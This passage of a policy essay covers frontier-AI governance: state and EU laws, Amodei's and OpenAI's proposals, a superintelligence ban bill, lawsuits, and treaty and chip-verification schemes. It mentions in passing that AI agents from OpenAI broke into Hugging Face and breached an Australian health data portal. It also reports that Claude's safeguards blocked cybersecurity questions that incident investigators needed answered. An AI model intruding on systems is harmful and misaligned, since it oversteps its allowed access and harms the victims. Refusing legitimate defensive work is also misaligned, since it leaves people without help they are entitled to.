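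Others make parts of the same argument. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic and could change whenever they get in the company's way. Karpf also argues that industry monitoring fails without a government able to impose heavy fines.

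The claim that Anthropic needs relief from spending is weak. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand. The argument fits OpenAI better, since its losses were still growing, according to The American Conservative.

A slowdown by the leading companies would also work poorly as a cartel unless every developer took part. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If the closed developers stopped for six months and the others kept up their pace, the downloadable models would end up about two months ahead. Morningstar, an investment research company, puts the fall in the price of AI work at 97 percent since the end of 2024, for the same amount of work at the same level of performance. Companies that held back would probably lose customers before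 they could raise prices.

However, a pause that did cover everyone would have to restrict downloadable models as well, as the critics fear. Those restrictions would make it harder for victims of cyberattacks to investigate them. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used GLM, a downloadable Chinese model, to work out what the intruders had done in the July attack, because Claude's safeguards blocked the cybersecurity questions it needed to ask.

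A rule can enrich the companies that lobby for it and still prevent a disaster, so its terms matter more than the companies' motives. An agreement that developers negotiate in private, with no end date and no outside judge, would deserve most of Ferguson's suspicion. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one whose conditions rule out ordinary collusion. Such an exemption could forbid any discussion of prices or customers, let an independent tester decide when a pause starts and ends, and exclude weaker models.

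Developers can do two things without an antitrust exemption. They may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. American antitrust law has protected joint lobbying since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, even when the proposed law would hurt the lobbyists' competitors. Each developer may also slow down on its own and hope that others follow, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. If OpenAI and Google independently chose the same wait, they would probably break no law, but any of the three companies could drop it the next day.

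## What national law can require, and where it stops

A statute could take that choice away from all three companies, because it binds every developer it covers until legislators repeal it. The American laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but give no official the power to hold back a dangerous model. European officials have that power over models offered in Europe.

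### What three American states require

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the risks they found.

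The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a person directed the attack on the power company in the four-week example, the blackout would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

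Even where the definition applies, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to finish testing before release. The company could release its model on Monday and disclose the same day that a test was unfinished. This would break the law only if the company's own framework required the test result before release. The fine would then be at most $1 million, a thousandth of what the delay would cost, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

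A developer also has a reason to promise little in the framework, because the state can enforce it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

SB 53 may be more useful for getting bad news to directors. Large developers must give risk staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers may not punish risk staff for reporting dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act. This protection does not list outside evaluators, so it may not have helped the two OpenAI researchers who believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators.

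Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

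New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1st 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern. Both require incident reports within 72 hours and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. WSGR Data Advisor describes this as an audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

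California and New York both came close to banning the release of dangerous AI models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test such a model for dangers, reduce the ones it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk,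 and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of that size could change the decision in the four-week example. Without a fine, the company loses $0.5 billion on balance by waiting. If its turnover is $50 billion, it could owe up to $1.5 billion for releasing a model without adequate testing. It should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of the full fine is more than one in three.

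Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not its duties on frontier models. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, a year or more later than planned.

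The European rules have a large gap because they generally don't apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Neither law stops a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor.

China does not seem to have a law aimed specifically at frontier models, but its officials can already keep a model from the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. An official technical standard calls for testing the model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of which it must answer acceptably. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as challenges to socialist values,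 rather than weapons or loss of control. The measures exempt research and services that the Chinese public can't use.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | In force | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 operations on the European market | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, within the EU |
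| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same developers | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Public services that could influence opinion | August 2023 | Set by other laws | Yes, for services to the Chinese public |

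### The federal government and the states

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order lets developers share models with the government before release but doesn't require it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord is voluntary too. Yet that same month the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government can evidently stop a model when it wants to. A statute would add a published standard, so that developers would know in advance what leads to a suspension and could challenge one in court.

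Officials are also looking at older laws. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts reports that the White House's task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them.

Most of the debate in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state law (preemption). In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI regulation for ten years without replacing it with federal rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Technology companies complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow. This is a stronger objection to broad AI rules than to frontier ones, because the three frontier laws ask for nearly the same documents from a handful of very rich companies.

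Anthropic has been on both sides of this dispute. In October 2026 its lobbyists were offering Congress a draft bill that would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

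Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in the summer. The FRONTIER Act gives officials much more power to write detailed rules and order emergency shutdowns. Bullock acknowledges that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. The June suspension gives Anthropic an obvious reason to worry about such abuse.

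Bullock called Amodei's November essay very good but was much harsher about Anthropic's lobbying. He told readers to judge the company by its actions and predicted that it would keep opposing strong laws, according to Common Dreams (2026). He suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then state publicly whether it supports the bill, which is a good test.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They have largely resisted weakening state laws, so a bill that overrides California's rules and offers little in return will be harder to pass. They will also be able to summon executives and demand documents without the president's agreement. But President Trump can veto a new statute, and overriding his veto takes two thirds of both chambers. He has rejected sweeping rules, although HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and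 SpaceX* notes that he has expressed some openness to more guardrails. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Amodei's five principles

The law that Amodei outlined on November 30th would fill most of the gaps in the state laws. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives a full account of its five principles:

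1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Officials could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

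Companies that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits for harm they caused through carelessness.

The wait in the fourth principle would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. Suppose a developer now takes six months to build each new model with help from the last one, and AI eventually cuts that to ten days. A 90-day wait would then reduce the number of models it could build in a year from 36 to three or four, because each would take 100 days. At today's pace, the rule would hinder developers little, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

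Three or four models a year is still nearly twice the pace in the example before AI sped up development, and a 60-day wait would allow five. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The law would also have to define what counts as a much more capable model. Otherwise a developer could make many small upgrades, each too small to trigger the wait.

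### Common standards or a ban

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

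OpenAI's proposed limits would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of eight, and better models score lower. Because perplexity is a single number, regulators could write it into a rule. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published. For now, the proposal is an invitation to other developers and not a draft law, because it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

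In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Companies that broke the ban could face dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could not treat these penalties as a business expense, as it could a $1 million fine.

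The ban's effect depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds people across most domains. The summary's wording might already cover today's best models, which match skilled people on many kinds of task. The press release's wording probably would not, since none of the six models that Epoch tried on its own staff's work met Epoch's standard for an employee.

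Employees of several AI companies have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and a veto would be likely in the next Congress. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The sponsors answer that the United States should seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

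### The case against new law

Some opponents of new rules think existing law is enough. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, from October 2025, argues that courts already make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and that people know too little about AI to regulate its development well. It proposes having developers disclose how they handle risk, and blocking several kinds of state AI law for three years while everyone learns more.

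Liability is much weaker protection against catastrophes that no company could pay for. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a November 10th filing that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover.

Others distrust the officials who would enforce new rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the people who could switch it off. He also shares the FTC chairman's worry that regulation would keep newcomers out. Anthropic's October draft would make officials get a judge's approval, which is a sensible answer to the first complaint. Exempting smaller developers, as the state laws do with a revenue threshold, partly answers the second.

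### The lawsuit to stop development

On November 12th 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They are using existing law to seek an immediate order that would ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model.

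The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. Another California statute helps them by barring developers from claiming in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

To sue under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association. The companies may respond that the legislature has already decided, in SB 53, how to handle catastrophic risk. But SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

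Even so, the groups are unlikely to get the full order. A judge can easily find that agents broke into Hugging Face and order OpenAI to prevent another attack. Forbidding five companies to build models that do not yet exist is a much bigger step, especially when legislators have considered and rejected stricter rules. If the case goes far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal safety documents, which could be useful whatever the outcome.

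State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. An order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue, and even an order against all five companies would not cover Chinese companies.

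### Developers and models out of reach

An American federal statute would reach further than any other country's, because the five most important developers are all American. It could make all five wait four weeks at the same time, so none would fear losing customers to the others. But it would not apply to Chinese developers, who trail by about seven months on average. If they kept up their pace, a six-month stop would use up most of the American lead.

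A developer could not escape these laws just by moving its data centres abroad. SB 53, for example, applies to whoever trains the model, wherever the chips are. Its text also covers foreign developers, so Alibaba would be a large frontier developer if it used enough computing to train its Qwen models, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

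Thresholds based on computing can also miss capable models. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses at each step and the tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. DeepSeek published these figures for its V3 model of December 2024, which used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 was close to the best American models of its day on many tests.

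A downloadable model is even harder to control once it is released. A government can fine the developer and stop local companies from offering the model, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A ban on using the model would mostly affect people who obey the law and do little to stop attackers.

Officials also know less about the models than the companies do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one by one is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for Amodei's second and fifth principles and for the Sanders-Casar approval process. It is less serious for the 60 to 90 day wait, because an official only has to judge whether a model is much more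 capable than the last one, which is easier than judging whether it is safe.

### Whether one large market can set the rules

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford argues that one jurisdiction can often regulate companies everywhere. She describes how companies adopt European standards worldwide because they can't afford to lose European customers and find it cheaper to make one product than two. This requires a large market with strict rules and officials able to enforce them. The regulated activity or product must also be hard to move to another jurisdiction and hard to split into separate versions for different markets.

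Parts of AI safety fit this description well. A developer that tests a model for the EU has results it can use in every other country, and anyone in the world can read the framework it publishes for California. Companies also often don't carry out threats to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. A company gains little by moving its headquarters, because these laws apply based on where its customers are.

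Companies can much more easily vary release dates by country. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from Europe because of uncertainty over regulation, but released them elsewhere. The company in the four-week example could likewise sell its model in the United States on Monday and in Europe four weeks later. European hospitals would wait those four weeks for help with their security, while an attacker in another country could use the model against a European power company immediately.

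Market access gives a government even less influence over what a developer does internally, since a company that uses a model only for its own research has no customers to lose. If California imposed a 90-day wait on that research, a developer could move its researchers to Texas and keep selling to Californians. A federal law would apply in Texas too, but the developer could still move the researchers abroad. That would be harder, since it would need enough chips in a country willing to host it, and would have to persuade the researchers to emigrate.

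## Agreement between states to limit dangerous development

A developer can escape a national law only if another country will host it, and a treaty could leave it with nowhere to go. The argument for such a treaty is that harm from AI crosses borders, but each state waits for the others to act because it may lose ground if it restrains its own developers and another state does not. On this view, states can all slow down only under an agreement that every party can check.

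The first step is the easiest to support. If the model in the four-week example helps someone black out a city, the city could be Shanghai as easily as Chicago. AI agents have also crossed borders without anyone telling them to. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

It is less certain how quickly a state that paused would lose its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that is also six months behind and finds that it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes longer because the follower initially owes 81 percent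 of its progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what China can do.

Gan also finds that national rules can backfire. If the follower keeps racing, a rule that delays the use of new models in research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a rule of this kind.

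The last two steps follow the logic of the two companies with unfinished tests, except that no government above the states can impose a rule. But the conclusion is too strong, because on either estimate the United States could slow its developers for some months without anyone's agreement. A pause of several years probably could not last unless the United States had some way of knowing that the other side had paused too.

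Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to giving one country dominance. This would need no treaty, but each government would have to judge from outside how close a rival was to dominance, and a wrong guess could start a war.

### Who accepts the argument and who doesn't

On July 28th 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to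 build them. The signatories worry most about recursive self-improvement that moves faster than people can follow.

The statement does not yet call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who has talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option of one. That made the statement easy to sign. It is also fairly easy to act on, since a government can fund research on inspection methods without promising to use them.

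Scher and his colleagues go much further and propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They also argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop development well before they expect danger. They accept that the political will for this does not exist.

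Some critics reject the argument because they think the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." If he is right, that is a good reason to reject a ban that lasts decades, but a weaker reason to reject shared security tests or a hotline, because an attack on a power grid would do serious harm even if it didn't threaten human survival.

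Others doubt that China would keep its word. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks harder. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". Chinese officials have similar doubts about Americans, or soon would. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Supporters reply that a treaty with inspections is meant for countries that don't trust each other, so the question is whether the inspections would work.

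The Trump administration's main objection to an agreement is that keeping an American lead is safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers use Chinese models and that the country's best protection is for American developers to stay ahead. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, which stands for "super intelligence". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both remarks.

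Bessent's argument is reasonable when applied to attacks by other people, but a lead doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the leading country. A lead may also create what political scientists call a security dilemma, where Americans see their lead as defensive but Beijing sees it as a threat and has more reason to race.

The remaining objection is that an agreement would preserve the lead of the countries now ahead. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. For much the same reason, India has refused since the 1960s to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to everyone else. For China, the strength of the objection depends on how far behind the country is. If its government believes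 China Daily's figure of around 3 percent, it may expect to catch up soon and would give up that chance by joining. Smaller countries would give up any chance of becoming leaders, though a promise of shared access to AI might persuade some to join.

### A treaty that would ban new frontier models

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide limit on training, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is much more detailed, and its rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses.

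| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers must report the run first, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would have stopped DeepSeek from training R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, so the company in the four-week example could still sell its model if it had finished training before the treaty took effect, but it could not train the next one. A technical body could make exceptions for systems such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

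Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would form the executive council and could later add other states, and each would have a veto. Other states would join as ordinary members, and states that stayed out could not buy AI chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

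The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Its drafters call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but think it unavoidable, because better methods would let people build the same dangerous model with fewer chips.

Under the draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. A serious flaw is that the council decides by consensus and begins with only two members, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The other country would still learn something from a veto, and the draft lets both countries keep spying on each other.

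A country accused of a breach would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would accept an air strike by the other on its data centres, so the threat would mostly work against weaker states.

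A country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement, compared with three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips. North Korea's example suggests that a country determined to leave might not comply.

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, though Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems. Ending the halt would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong it indefinitely, with or without good reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers a hypothetical treaty between China and the members of NATO, notes that most proposals plan for an end because broad limits give up so many benefits.

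### Pausing later and for less time

The AI Futures Project, which aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, has a less restrictive proposal called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in the audited centres. Research would be open to view.

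This gives up far less than the MIRI draft does, since AI would keep improving for years before the pause and could do a great deal for medicine. But much more dangerous systems would exist when the pause began. Scher and colleagues object that once someone has trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

Gan worries that a pause gets harder to keep as it goes on. In his model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the start. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. A shorter warning requires closer monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value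 to one of the two countries. In the main example, this happens when the warning time drops below 6.9 months.

| Assumption | How long both countries can gain from keeping the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

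Every figure is well short of the five years in Plan A. Limiting new chips as well as new models would help, because growth in computing is what shortens the warning time. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain. They also leave out a security risk that may matter more than money. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security.

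### How many chips it takes to cheat

Both plans rely on counting chips, since a large training run needs thousands of them for weeks or months. The time is

days = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per second × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at most. In practice perhaps 40 percent of that is useful, or about 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, then takes 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29.

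Ten thousand such chips, with their cooling, draw more than 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach even the draft's much lower limit of 10^24 operations.

But training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years.

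| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 120 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 14 |

After a little over four years, the run would fit under the 10^24 limit. After six, it would need only 14 chips, fewer than the draft would monitor. The council could keep lowering the limits, but it would end up inspecting ordinary offices. This is the reason for the ban on research. If the ban cut the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.5, it would take about 16 years before the run could fit on 16 chips. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate credits a single invention, the transformer design that today's language models use, with a sevenfold saving.

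Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. If there were 5 million and inspectors accounted for 99 percent, the missing 50,000 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are missing, however small their share of the total.

### Checking what the chips are doing

After finding a data centre, inspectors still need to know whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six fairly independent ways to find out. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips can log the chips' activity, devices on the cables can record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters can estimate how heavily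 the chips are being used. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

Power meters would work together with spot checks. A developer would declare what it had run and keep records. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on a small set of computers that both countries trusted and see whether the results matched. The meters would show whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity. If the declared work used only 70 percent of it, the developer would have to say what the rest was for.

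None of the technical methods is ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around them until much more research is done, including basic work on tamper-proof sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects them to be critical if governments want an agreement soon. It also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspections reveal fewer secrets.

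Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87 percent if 100 people know, but only 18 percent if ten do. Under the MIRI draft, secrecy agreements could not stop people from reporting a breach, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would help someone who had already left the country more than someone still inside it.

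A chip count can't show whether a model is safe, so any agreement on safety standards would also need evaluators. But Beijing is unlikely to trust METR, an American non-profit, to report on what Anthropic is doing. The MIRI draft would instead let the United States and China post auditors in high-risk organisations. Chinese auditors inside OpenAI would reassure Beijing far more than reports from METR, but they would alarm almost everyone in Washington.

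*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse inspection tools and that publishing the methods may help others evade inspection. A government that can see what every large data centre is doing also has a powerful means of surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking only the largest users of chips and requiring several parties to approve any action that shuts chips down.

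### What earlier agreements checked

| Agreement | What it checks | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Inspectors account for nuclear material in states without weapons | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and one of them left the treaty to build them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nothing routinely | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale |
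| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries report what they make and trade, and scientists measure the air | Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals |

IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material, which is similar to counting AI chips. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and try to detect within about a month if that much goes missing in usable form. For years they mainly checked what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the protocol.

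Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caught North Korea when their measurements did not match the plutonium it had declared, but they could not stop its weapons program. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared that 15 or more would have them by the 1970s. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with America's promises to defend its allies.

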